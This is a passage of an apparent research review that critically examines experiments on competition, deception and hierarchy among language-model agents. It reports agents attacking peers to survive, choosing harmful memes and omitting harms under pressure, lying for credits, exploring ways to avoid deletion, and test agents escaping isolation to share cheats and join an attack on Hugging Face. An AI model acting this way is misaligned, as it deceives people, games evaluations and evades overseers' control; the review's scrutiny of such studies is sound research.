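This measure may make the link with proposals look stronger than it is. An agent that proposes nothing to others has zero authority by definition, so some correlation is guaranteed. A match between a proposal and a decision also doesn't prove influence. If a skilled potter already intends to make pots, whoever suggests it will appear to have authority over the potter. An experimenter could measure influence by randomly withholding some proposals from their intended recipients and checking whether those agents decide differently.

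The prompts didn't assign ranks, but they did mention status. After each round, every agent rated the others' actions on several scales, including how much an action showed respect or acknowledged status and how far it was an attempt to command. Another prompt called the agent "a strategic social agent" and described its contacts as allies, neutral agents and adversaries.

Ji and colleagues tested this apparatus by removing the parts for emotion, moral judgement and social identity. Average authority fell by 70 per cent with DeepSeek-V3 and by 39 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They take this as evidence that the social order comes from the agents' design and is not just a tendency of language models. That seems right, but the design consists largely of questions about status, power and trust. Agents that answer such questions every round may well act on their answers, so the result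 is weak evidence that authority forms unprompted.

There are also two reasons to be cautious about the reported results. In one table, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini have identical values on four measures, mostly to three decimal places, which is very unlikely for two different models. The finding that authority goes to agents who are well regarded within a family rests on a coefficient of 0.603 in one analysis. Another analysis of the same model with the same balance of skills gives 0.070, which is not significant, though the difference may come from how the two analyses were set up.

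### Is there a survival instinct?

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models into a simulated world modelled on Sugarscape. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and dies when it has none left. It can also share energy, reproduce, or attack, which kills another agent and takes its energy. The prompt described the world and these actions but gave the agents no goal, not even survival.

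In a simulation of up to 60 agents, only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked others, and GPT-4o also shared a great deal. The researchers then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way to get more except from each other. An agent that stayed still would last 20 steps, and one that killed its neighbour immediately might last about 40. The researchers ran this test with the usual prompt and with one that presented the situation as a game. In a separate test, they told a single agent to fetch a treasure that lay beyond lethal poison.

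| Model | Attacks, usual prompt | Attacks, "game" prompt | Goes for the treasure through poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |

With the usual prompt, GPT-4o never shared energy in this test, although it had shared freely in the larger world. Before one attack, an agent told its neighbour, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83 per cent of trials with the same prompt.

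All the attack rates are multiples of one sixth, and the reported spreads also fit six trials per model. GPT-4o therefore seems to have attacked in five of six trials with the usual prompt and in one of six with the game prompt. If the wording made no difference, a gap that large would still occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The table is therefore some evidence that wording matters, but it doesn't establish how much. The comparison with the larger simulation doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity either, because the number of agents also changed.

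Masumori and Ikegami suggest that training on large amounts of text gives models survival-oriented habits. But the models that killed to live longer were not the most reluctant to enter the poison, though they should have been if one survival instinct explained both behaviors. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always went into the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually refused to go in.

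The agents that refused to enter the poison may not have been choosing survival over the task. Agents that always obeyed averaged 6.7 on the researchers' measure of progress with poison in the way and between 12.7 and 14 without it, which suggests that the poison killed them before they reached the treasure. A robot that cared only about fetching treasure would also have had no reason to go in, just as Omohundro's chess-playing robot would resist being switched off.

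### When the prompt asks for survival

Survival was an explicit aim in an experiment by Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*. Five small language models had to pay for their own thinking. The energy used by each call to a model was:

C = 0.015 × T × √S

Here T is the number of tokens the model generated and S is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Generating a thousand tokens used 30 units of energy for a model with 4 billion parameters and 45 for one with 9 billion. Agents earned 200, 500 or 800 units by answering exam questions of increasing difficulty, and two agents that solved the same question split the reward. An agent with no energy stopped running until another agent donated some.

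The experiment compared two versions of one sentence in the prompt. The competitive version gave each agent the goal "to maximize your own energy", while the cooperative version made the goal the total energy of all the agents. Both prompts also told the agents that their main motivation was to stay active. Agents given the cooperative version started donating energy to revive others, and some gave so much that they shut down. One sentence setting a group goal was therefore enough, at least sometimes, to outweigh both an explicit instruction to survive and any survival instinct the models had learned in training.

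In one variant, the agents could also sabotage each other at little loss to themselves. They rarely did, although in the competitive version they sometimes made self-serving recommendations to other agents. The rarity of sabotage may be weak evidence of the models' goodwill. Five agents normally had 12 questions a day to choose from, so an agent had little to gain from harming a rival unless it wanted to finish first. To test whether agents would use sabotage to gain rank, researchers could tell them to end up with more energy than anyone else and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

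### Saying one thing and doing another

Agents can mislead rivals through announcements as well as recommendations. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), agents ran small economies that drew on a shared natural environment, and they could attack their neighbours. An attacker needed more military blocks than its target. If it had five and the target had two, for example, each side lost two, and the attacker could seize up to three of the target's industrial blocks. In some versions of the experiment, agents first declared whom they meant to attack.

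Agents made false declarations even when the prompt did not say that lying was allowed. When the prompt did allow it, they deceived more often, mainly by bluffing or diverting attention rather than by attacking a neighbour they had promised to spare. Agents that knew the current state of the environment lied less.

The experimenters had still created the opportunity, just as giving foragers a shove action makes shoving possible. They also made attacks profitable and asked the agents to announce their plans without requiring them to follow through. A mismatch between an announcement and the next move isn't always a lie, because an agent may announce an attack sincerely and then write a different plan when the model runs again. The agent keeps no intention between runs unless the program saves one.

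### Harmful memes under threat of elimination

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied what agents would do to stay in a market. In each round, an agent read about a real news event, chose a meme about it and posted the meme to an online community, where it earned upvotes. Some of the memes contained slurs, false claims presented as fact or calls for violence. Every version of the prompt warned that harmful memes might be removed. In the high-pressure version, the agent could stay only while it met a target.

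All ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by 14.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39 to 61 per cent, and Mistral Small's from 31 to 38 per cent. The figures for individual models are uncertain because the samples are small. GPT-5.1 made 9 and then 14 harmful choices out of 23, and chance alone would produce such a difference about a quarter of the time. The agreement among the models is stronger evidence. If pressure had no effect, ten independent models would all move in the same direction only once in 512 experiments. These models come from four families, so they aren't fully independent, but the direction of the effect is still convincing.

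The team also varied the parts of the pressure and attributes the effect mainly to the rule that a failing agent is eliminated, not to the size of the reward or the threatening language. The finding therefore depends less on one dramatic phrase than the attack rates in the two-agent survival test do.

When Sakib and colleagues had three models advise a client instead of investing on their own behalf, harmful choices rose by 9.1 points on average, so self-protection may not explain the agents' behavior. They seem to have pursued the target for its own sake, regardless of who stood to lose. They also adopted the harmful strategy from the first round, before they had any losses to learn from. They weren't told that harmful memes usually earned the most upvotes in this market, so they must have learned to expect this beforehand, presumably from text about how social media works.

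The expectation often hurt their results. Six of the ten models earned a lower return under pressure than without it, and GPT-5.1's return fell by 84 per cent. In tournaments, the more ethical agents finished higher overall. Yet agents whose memes had been taken down kept choosing harmful ones at high rates. A reward-trained agent would probably have changed its behaviour after enough such losses, but these models were not retrained between rounds and could learn only from the prompt.

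Pressure changed what the agents wrote as well as what they did. GPT-5.1 mentioned a risk or harm every time it chose a harmful meme without pressure, but only 43 per cent of the time under pressure. The models were leaving out harms they could recognise. When asked to judge 92 of the memes outside the market, they called 81 harmful, but they had acknowledged harm for only 49 of the same memes when choosing them under pressure. The researchers detected these acknowledgements with a fixed list of words and treat them only as the model's reports, which may not reflect how it reached its choice.

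### Training models to win an audience

The experiments so far varied the prompts but kept the models fixed. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained the models themselves, so their experiment is closer to those with reward-trained agents in the earlier sections. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and a simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o mini, picked one. El and Zou then trained the model to produce more texts like the winners. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

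The models trained with text feedback beat their untrained versions in 50.5 to 57.5 per cent of comparisons. GPT-4o then checked the texts for several kinds of harm, and human evaluators validated its judgements. The table shows the percentage of texts with each kind of harm before and after this training.

| Task and problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
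| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6 per cent rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter.

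El and Zou's results suggest a weaker link between competitive success and dishonesty than the trade-off they describe. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly more persuasive, with a win rate of 50.5 per cent, while Llama's social media posts won over more of the simulated audience and contained less disinformation. The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in vote share with Qwen's rises in disinformation and populism.

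A useful control would be a third version of each model, trained on texts picked at random from the same pairs. If its honesty also declined, the cause would be the extra training, which may weaken a model's earlier habits of following instructions, rather than the audience's preferences. The researchers did repeat the experiments with a second simulated audience, based on demographic profiles. They also showed people pairs of product descriptions by Llama, and the participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, so the persuasive effect isn't limited to simulated customers.

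The rivalry in this experiment took place outside the agents, through the audience's choices, which acted like a fitness function. A model did not have to respond to an opponent while writing a pitch, and during training its competitor was another draft of its own. The models did not need to want approval for this to happen, just as Ray's parasites did not need to want hosts.

### What rewording can and can't settle

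In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reviewed simulations of society built on language models. They found many researchers judged their simulations by whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable, and that even the more rigorous checks fell short. They argued that language models may make the old problems of agent-based modelling worse, partly because it is hard to see why a model acts as it does. In a position paper from the same year, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues were more hopeful and treated the main difficulties as solvable.

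Part of this dispute is about whether the agents resemble people. That matters to a sociologist who wants to learn about real villages, but much less to someone who wants to know what the agents themselves do. For both, the agents' behaviour is hard to explain. Researchers can trace a ranking in DomWorld back to the formula for a fight, but there is no such formula for GPT-4o's decision to attack its neighbour, and the reasons it writes down may be no more reliable than the reasoning in the meme market.

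Ji and colleagues have tried to rule out training as the explanation. They point out that their simulated families kept their distance from each other, whereas a model trained to be agreeable might be expected to cooperate with everyone. This is a fair reply to the idea that such training produced the result, but the model could still have learned the behaviour from human writing, which contains many feuding families. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully exclude such influences.

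Barkett accepts that the models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of Berger's experiment, but argues that the models did more than repeat it. One of his reasons is that their responses varied between trials. They would have varied anyway, because each trial used a different review and the settings allowed some randomness. Another reason is that seniority mainly made senior models defer less, which he considers unlike the findings in people. The effect was that uneven only in the mixed pairs. In the identical pairs, the senior model's deference fell by 18 points and the junior's rose by 15.

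Rewording the prompt can show that a behaviour depends on particular words, but a behaviour that survives rewording may still come from the training text. A model could recognise a struggle for survival from its structure, even if the prompt calls energy "tokens" and an attack "option C". A useful second test would keep the wording and change the payoffs. If attacking used more energy than it gained, an agent responding to the payoffs should stop, while one repeating a pattern from its training text might continue.

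The most direct test would change the training text. Barkett suggests comparing ordinary models with models trained on text that leaves out social psychology. But a model can also learn how juniors treat seniors from novels, office emails and school stories, so the filter would have to remove far more than the research literature. A model trained on the remaining text might not understand the prompt well enough to take part in the experiment.

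## Language-model agents in open-ended worlds and online

In an open-ended simulation, researchers put language-model agents in a town or on a social network, let them interact for days or weeks and record what happens. This gives feuds and alliances time to develop, unlike Barkett's single exchanges between two models. But long runs are expensive, so researchers repeat them only a few times. Many things also happen at once, so any event could have several causes.

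The best-known early example is *Generative Agents* (2023), by Joon Sung Park and co-authors, whose characters lived in a simulated town called Smallville. The program stored each character's memories, scored them for importance and periodically condensed them into broader reflections. According to *Emergence World* (2026), by Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, the aim was believable social behaviour, and the runs covered one to seven simulated days. The simulation in *Emergence World* ran for 15 real days and gave the agents far more reasons for conflict.

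### The rules of Emergence World

Emergence AI released Emergence World, a simulated town, in May 2026. According to Verdict, the company builds autonomous agents, and systems to coordinate them, for businesses. It therefore has a commercial interest in how people think about such agents.

Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* compared five worlds of ten agents each. Four worlds each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mixture of the four. The worlds were towns with more than 40 places to visit and more than 120 tools, which are actions a model can call by name. The company says it ran each configuration "several times" and took its figures from one representative run. The numbers varied between runs, but the overall outcome of each world was consistent.

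The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. The designers still gave the agents tools for punching, stealing and setting fire to a building, because they wanted to confront the agents with moral dilemmas. The arson tool came with an instruction to use it only if the agent's character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

Agents could also profit from crime. They lost energy constantly, died if it reached zero, and needed credits to recharge. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more in regular contests, where agents presented their achievements and the others voted on who deserved a grant. A thief took all of its victim's credits, up to ten, so a new agent could lose all its credits in one theft.

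Besides energy, the prompt gave each agent a level of "influence" to maintain. Agents could restore influence by getting proposals accepted, writing blogs and public notices, or acting to "assert social dominance" through physical interactions. The examples of these interactions ranged from hugging to punching and intimidating, with a note that physical violence was criminal. Dominance was therefore part of the designed objective, almost explicitly. An agent that punched a neighbour when its influence was low was using a method listed in its instructions. The 360 public posts in the mixed world are no better evidence that agents wanted status, because posting also restored influence.

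Some of the roles also encouraged conflict. The "conflict mediator" was told to "manufacture productive conflict", and its methods included physical confrontation. The "resource strategist" could use its resources to build loyalty or "destabilize rivals". The agents had several goals, even if, as Emergence AI writes, the environment as a whole had none.

These instructions make the study weak evidence that language models compete or seek rank unprompted. It is more useful for comparing how different models respond to the same temptations.

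### Crime, survival and votes

The company counted successful punches, thefts and acts of arson as crimes.

| World | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Moderate, with regular dissent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 in about four days | 0 | A few proposals before the collapse |
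| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | None |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | The most votes, with frequent disagreement |

The Gemini and Grok agents committed crimes at about the same rate, 4.6 per agent per day, if all ten Grok agents lived for the full four days. Gemini's total was nearly four times Grok's, but its world also lasted nearly four times as long. Crimes made up a similar share of each model's actions, at 5.3 per cent for Gemini and 4.6 per cent for Grok.

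Yet all ten Gemini agents survived and all ten Grok agents died, so violence alone can't explain the collapse. Punches didn't kill agents in this world, who died only if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them. GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost no crimes, but all died within seven days because they failed to do what was needed to stay alive. Only one run per world was reported, so it would be risky to conclude that the amount of crime determines whether a society of agents survives.

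Within hours of the start of the run in the Grok world, an agent called Blackbox punched one called Anchor, and Anchor hit back in the same minute. About an hour later, an agent called Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. Five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day, and the chains of retaliation continued throughout the run. These fights do not look like the start of a pecking order, because a dominance relationship requires one side to start yielding and neither side did in this excerpt.

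Akkil and colleagues did not measure who yielded to whom, but they released their logs of tool calls. Someone could use these to check whether one member of each pair gradually stopped hitting back, which would be close to the measure Rachum and colleagues used for Chicken Coop.

In the mixed world, crimes rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the population had developed some restraint. A simpler explanation is that most of the possible offenders and victims were dead. By the company's own account, crimes levelled off when seven of the ten agents died.

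The exact counts are also uncertain. The company gives 352 crimes for the mixed world, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. For one agent, the breakdown lists 28 acts of arson, but an appendix lists 56. The contrast between hundreds of crimes and none holds despite these discrepancies, but small differences between models are hard to interpret.

### Claude agents in mixed company

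In the study's most widely discussed result, agents that used Claude committed no crimes in a world with only Claude agents, but in the mixed world, according to Emergence AI, they "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft". The company suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

The evidence for this is three acts by one agent. The mixed world had two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, which took 8,168 actions between them. Lovely committed no offences. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora, which used Gemini in this world, and then stole from it twice. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice.

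Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. Retaliation would explain it just as well. A population of Maynard Smith and Price's retaliators looks as peaceful as one that never fights, until an aggressive newcomer arrives. Kade may have had the same disposition in both worlds, but its home was burned down in only one of them.

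An experimenter could separate these explanations by placing one scripted arsonist among nine Claude agents. If the Claude agents stole only from the arsonist, they would be retaliating. If they also began to steal from neighbours that had never harmed them, a learned norm would be a much more convincing explanation. The platform can already simulate a single malicious agent, so the test looks feasible.

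Grok's agents changed far more, and in the opposite direction. Violations fell from 4.6 per cent of their actions in the all-Grok world to 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. The paper attributes this to the calmer agents around them, but Grok also had fewer of the quarrelsome roles in the mixed world. It played the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist in both worlds. In the all-Grok world it also played the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, who both took part in the first day's fights. Comparing only the three shared characters would remove this problem.

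Neither the model nor the role fully explains how many violations an agent committed. Three agents in the mixed world used Gemini. Flora committed 114 violations and Mira 102, together 91 per cent of the total. The third, Anchor, committed only three, even though it was the conflict mediator, and its rate per action was also much lower. Flora and Mira may have been caught in an escalating feud, or their roles may have happened to suit crime. More runs with the roles reassigned would help show which.

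### Begging, bribes and credits

Counts of punches, thefts and fires leave out a less visible kind of competition. In the Claude world, agents told their neighbours that they had no credits, would soon shut down and needed a gift, when records showed that they still had credits to spend. This is competition as this report uses the term, because agents needed credits to stay alive.

Akkil and colleagues used a language model to flag possible lies, then checked the flags against payment records. They confirmed 18 cases of begging under false pretences in the Claude world, which was the most peaceful, compared with seven in the mixed world, four in the Grok world and three in the Gemini world.

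That ranking is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers counted messages rather than incidents. A false claim sent to five neighbours counts five times. The Claude world's 29 flagged messages, including 11 from experiments the agents had openly declared, came from only about six episodes. Claude's agents also lived to the end, so they had more time to lie than Grok's.

Attempts to buy support mostly failed. In the Grok world alone, agents made about 25 offers to trade something for a vote and offered five bribes. Across all five worlds, the researchers could confirm only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes. In one of the two trades, the recipient publicly rejected the deal and returned the credits. Many of these agents evidently bargained for influence, but they had been prompted to restore their influence, and at least one had been prompted to lobby before votes.

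The paper also reports how unequally credits were distributed, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount. It was 0.48 in the Claude world, 0.51 in the Gemini world and 0.59 in the mixed world. The last figure is more extreme than it seems because it covers only the three survivors, and with three agents the coefficient can't exceed 0.67. If two of them had equal amounts, the third had about 92 per cent of the credits. As in Sugarscape, though, having more wealth doesn't by itself mean that an agent has a higher rank.

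### Emergence World 2

The company released a second version on 15 September 2026. In *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, Barkley (2026) describes a 16-day trial of seven worlds, run by models that included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each world had one reported trial. This time the researchers staged disruptions, such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When they believed humans might shut the experiment down, they explored ways to survive deletion.

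The vote may have been a mistake rather than an attack on a rival, just as a jury can convict an innocent person on false testimony without competing with the defendant. To call the vote competition, we would need evidence that the voters expected to gain from the agent's removal, for instance by dividing its credits.

The search for ways to survive is also hard to interpret. *Нова притеснителна симулация*, a Bulgarian news report, says the staged events included a false claim that human legislators were about to close the agents' world. It adds that each agent had an overall goal for its "life" in the town. In the first version, that goal began with the instruction to live. If the second version used similar wording, an agent that looked for a way to avoid deletion was pursuing the goal its designers gave it.

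According to the Bulgarian report, the all-Grok world again ended on the fourth day, when its agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. The early collapse of Grok worlds is one of the better-supported findings, since it also occurred in repeated runs of the first version. It is better evidence of the agents' inability to keep themselves alive than of their aggression.

The agents' language also changed. In the world of GPT-5.5 agents, messages became shorter and lost much of their grammar, while agents using Gemini 3.5 Flash became wordy and filled their messages with jargon. The researchers took this as a sign that the agents were trying to conceal their activities. The shorter messages could equally well be a convenience among agents that already know the context. If the agents are concealing their activities, they should write more obscurely when they think a human is reading,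 and the researchers could test that by varying what they tell the agents about their audience.

### Attention on networks for agents

On a social network, rank might take the form of followers or upvotes rather than won fights. Moltbook, a Reddit-style network restricted to AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks, according to *Agents of Chaos*. A study of Chirper.ai, an older network of the same kind, covered about 32,000 agents and 7 million posts. These populations are far larger than ten agents in a town, which makes it possible to measure how unequally attention is distributed.

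But unequal attention would be weak evidence of what the agents want. Suppose two equally good posts start with one upvote each, and every new reader upvotes one of them, choosing each with a probability equal to its share of the votes so far. In the long run, every split between the two posts is equally likely, so half the time one of them ends up with at least three quarters of the votes. A ranking appears even though the readers have no preference and the writers have no ambition, much as chance wins spread the dominance values in DomWorld.

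An experimenter could get better evidence by hiding upvotes from a randomly chosen half of the agents. If the agents that could see upvotes changed what they wrote to get more, they would be responding to attention. To show that they valued attention for its own sake, the experimenter would also have to rule out that upvotes served another goal, such as spreading a message or selling a product.

It is also hard to tell whether status-seeking on networks like Moltbook is emergent, because people set up the agents and can tell them what to post. If an owner instructs an agent to become famous, its pursuit of followers is a designed objective. Posts that an agent writes on its own schedule are better evidence of emergent behavior than posts written on request, but the owner's standing instructions may shape the scheduled posts too. A count of registered agents doesn't show how many were active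 or which posts were written on request.

### Agents that found one another

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks. Each was supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave one another messages. About 1,200 agents used this unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

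Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did by examining about 1,300 of their transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

In one respect, the incident is better evidence of unprompted organisation than Emergence World, because nobody had set out to build a society. No prompt mentioned influence, rivals or dominance. But one researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which may explain why they accepted requests from strangers so readily.

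One agent started the board to ask for help with a task that had no permitted solution. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. They mostly asked questions and made requests at first, then shifted mostly to sharing information and ideas. Some agents with the same task formed what they called "exact task teams", while larger groups of dozens or hundreds worked on cheating methods that could help with many different tasks.

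The agents had good reason to cooperate, because one agent's passing score did not reduce another's. Unlike an apple in Gathering, a useful discovery could help everyone who read about it. But the agents shared some equipment, and they developed signals such as HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner" to avoid interfering with one another. The signals did not always work, and the agents sometimes came into conflict.

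Some agents sacrificed their own chances for the group by running experiments that could ruin their own task but would give the others information. Certain long-running agents recruited for this, looking for agents with little of their budget left and persuading them to take the risk. One recruiter argued that its target had already lost any chance of a valid score and asked it to "please honor commit". Some recruits believed that they had already failed, so they were giving up less than it might appear.

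Agents that joined the attack generally reasoned that it would help the shared research, and they were inclined to help their "peers". Agents in another case gave a more competitive reason. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) describes a group of mathematical agents at Google DeepMind that had solved 37 of 71 problems when one of them found a way to cheat. The method spread through their shared library in 27 minutes. The DeepMind researchers classed 5 per cent of the agents as "converts", which hesitated at first and then cheated "out of competitive pressure". Another 24 per cent refused and reported the cheats. These labels are the researchers' own, and an agent's stated reason may not be why it acted as it did. Researchers could test for competitive pressure by hiding the other agents' results and checking whether the converts still cheated.

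### Was there a hierarchy?

Policy Tensor's essay *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA* claims that a hierarchy arose among the agents in the July incident. Whether the evidence supports this depends on what "hierarchy" means.

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived that the investigators call PHASEONE[big]. It appointed recruiters and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on to others. This was at least a chain of delegation with several levels, and nobody had assigned the positions in it.

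The agents did not all work under PHASEONE[big]. Even while it was active, it sent only about 10 per cent of the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work traceable to it, though with a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent. Many agents had already been pursuing the same projects before PHASEONE[big] began coordinating them.

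Even these figures may overstate how organised the group was, because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. They warn that these agents may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was. The investigators checked what they could by hand but could not read most of the material closely.

The leadership also changed. On 11 July, an agent called JAN183411 made a technical breakthrough in the attack and quickly became one of its main coordinators. This looks more like prestige than dominance, since its influence followed a demonstration of skill rather than a series of won conflicts. But it is weak evidence of esteem, because the other agents might have followed JAN183411's instructions only because it knew something they needed. The test for status proposed earlier is whether they would have kept deferring to it once they had the same knowledge.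 Most of the attack ended too soon to tell, and by the next morning the runs of all the central coordinators that the investigators had identified were over.

By the definitions used here, the agents had a division of labour with some hierarchical delegation, but the evidence does not establish a dominance hierarchy. Conflicts occurred, and some agents may have given way under pressure from a recruiter, but an agent does not submit when it accepts an assignment because it shares the goal.

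There is even less evidence of status-seeking. PHASEONE[big] was working toward a passing score on its own task, and coordinating other agents was a way to get one. It wrote in its reasoning that the agents should build a way to delegate, "not own everything". Stronger evidence would be a coordinator that kept its position when another agent could have done the job better.

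## What observed behaviour reveals about an agent's objective

In July 2026, PHASEONE[big] sent out hundreds of assignments. An onlooker could have concluded either that it wanted to lead or that it wanted to finish its own task. An agent's apparent objective can differ from its designed one for three reasons, and observers can often tell which one applies from the agent's score.

### No objective, an unforeseen method or the wrong goal

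Sometimes the designer sets no objective and the observer attributes one to the agents, as with Ray's parasites. In these cases, no score determines whether an agent succeeds or fails.

In other cases, agents met the designer's objective by social means that nobody had foreseen. Baker's hiders had to keep the seekers from eating, and did so by trapping them in a corner. This served the objective the hiders were rewarded for, so we don't need to suppose they had another. Researchers call it *specification gaming* when a flaw in the written objective allows a method the designer would have rejected.

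An agent can also learn a different goal from the one its designer rewarded. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this can happen even when the designer specified the objective correctly. The agent learns to pursue something that coincided with reward in training, and keeps pursuing it competently where it no longer brings reward, so it scores poorly.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a flawed objective and a wrongly learned goal can occur together. Suppose a designer wants a well-fed group of foragers but rewards each one only for the berries it eats. Chasing neighbours away from a bush raises a forager's score but leaves the group worse fed. If every bush in training had a neighbour beside it, the forager might also learn to chase neighbours for its own sake, and would then chase them even in a field without berries.

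### Running past the coin

The best-known demonstration of a wrongly learned goal uses the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to cross a level full of enemies and obstacles and reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

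Moving right and reaching the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the reward didn't distinguish between them, and moving right was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin at a random position in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

To test whether the agents were moving right or heading for the wall at the end, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agents ran through it in all 114 trials, which indicated that they were moving right. But a second network, which estimated future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The two parts of the system had learned different substitutes for the coin, so it is doubtful that the system had a single goal.

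The key-collecting agent that Thorstad mentions comes from the same work. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense, and it kept picking them all up when the researchers reversed the ratio.

The training objective may also matter. Standard training maximises the average reward across levels, so if the coin moves in one level out of a thousand, an agent that ignores it loses at most 0.1 per cent of its average reward. An alternative is to minimise the largest *regret*, the gap between what the agent earns in a level and the most it could have earned there. Missing the coin in a single level is then a serious failure, however rare such levels are. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible under the first objective but not under the second. In its experiments, current regret-based methods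 were more robust than standard training but did not always find the policy the theory requires.

### Where each behaviour was written in

None of the social experiments described earlier is a clear case of goal misgeneralisation, partly because few researchers moved trained agents into a world where the old behaviour no longer brought rewards. Most involve one of the other two mismatches, and in those cases it helps to know how much the designers had already supplied. The table gives one example of each kind of evidence. A prompt counts as part of the agent's rule.

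| Case | Actions | Payoffs | Agent's rule | Training data | Not written in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory: Maynard Smith and Price's contests | Fight gently, fight dangerously or retreat | Points for wins, injuries and lost time | Five fixed strategies | None | Which strategy is stable |
| Rule-based: DomWorld | Attack, chase and flee | None | When to attack, and a winner-loser effect | None | Who ranks where, and who ends up in the middle |
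| Evolved programs: Tierra | Run a neighbour's code | Limited space and processor time | One self-copying program | None | Parasites and cheats |
| Evolved robots: Floreano and colleagues | Move and light up | Points for food and against poison | A simple network with evolved weights | None | Lighting up away from food |
| Reward training: Rachum and colleagues | Escalate or yield | Make one-sided pairs stable | A standard learning algorithm | None | Who dominates whom, and the mostly linear order |
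| Language models, controlled: Barkett | Keep or change a rating | None | A prompt stating whose judgement takes precedence | Human writing about seniority | How far each model defers |
| Language models, open-ended: Emergence World | Punch, steal and burn, among many others | Energy, credits and influence | Roles and instructions in the prompt | Human writing about crime and feuds | Who attacks whom, and how often |

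The last column lists patterns of behaviour rather than goals. For example, the designers of Rachum's simulation left open which agent would dominate, but the winner wasn't necessarily trying to dominate.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Researchers call the attempt to work back from behaviour to a reward *inverse reinforcement learning*. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out its mathematics in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and identified a basic difficulty: a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their condition for a policy that takes action 1 in every state to be optimal:

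(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

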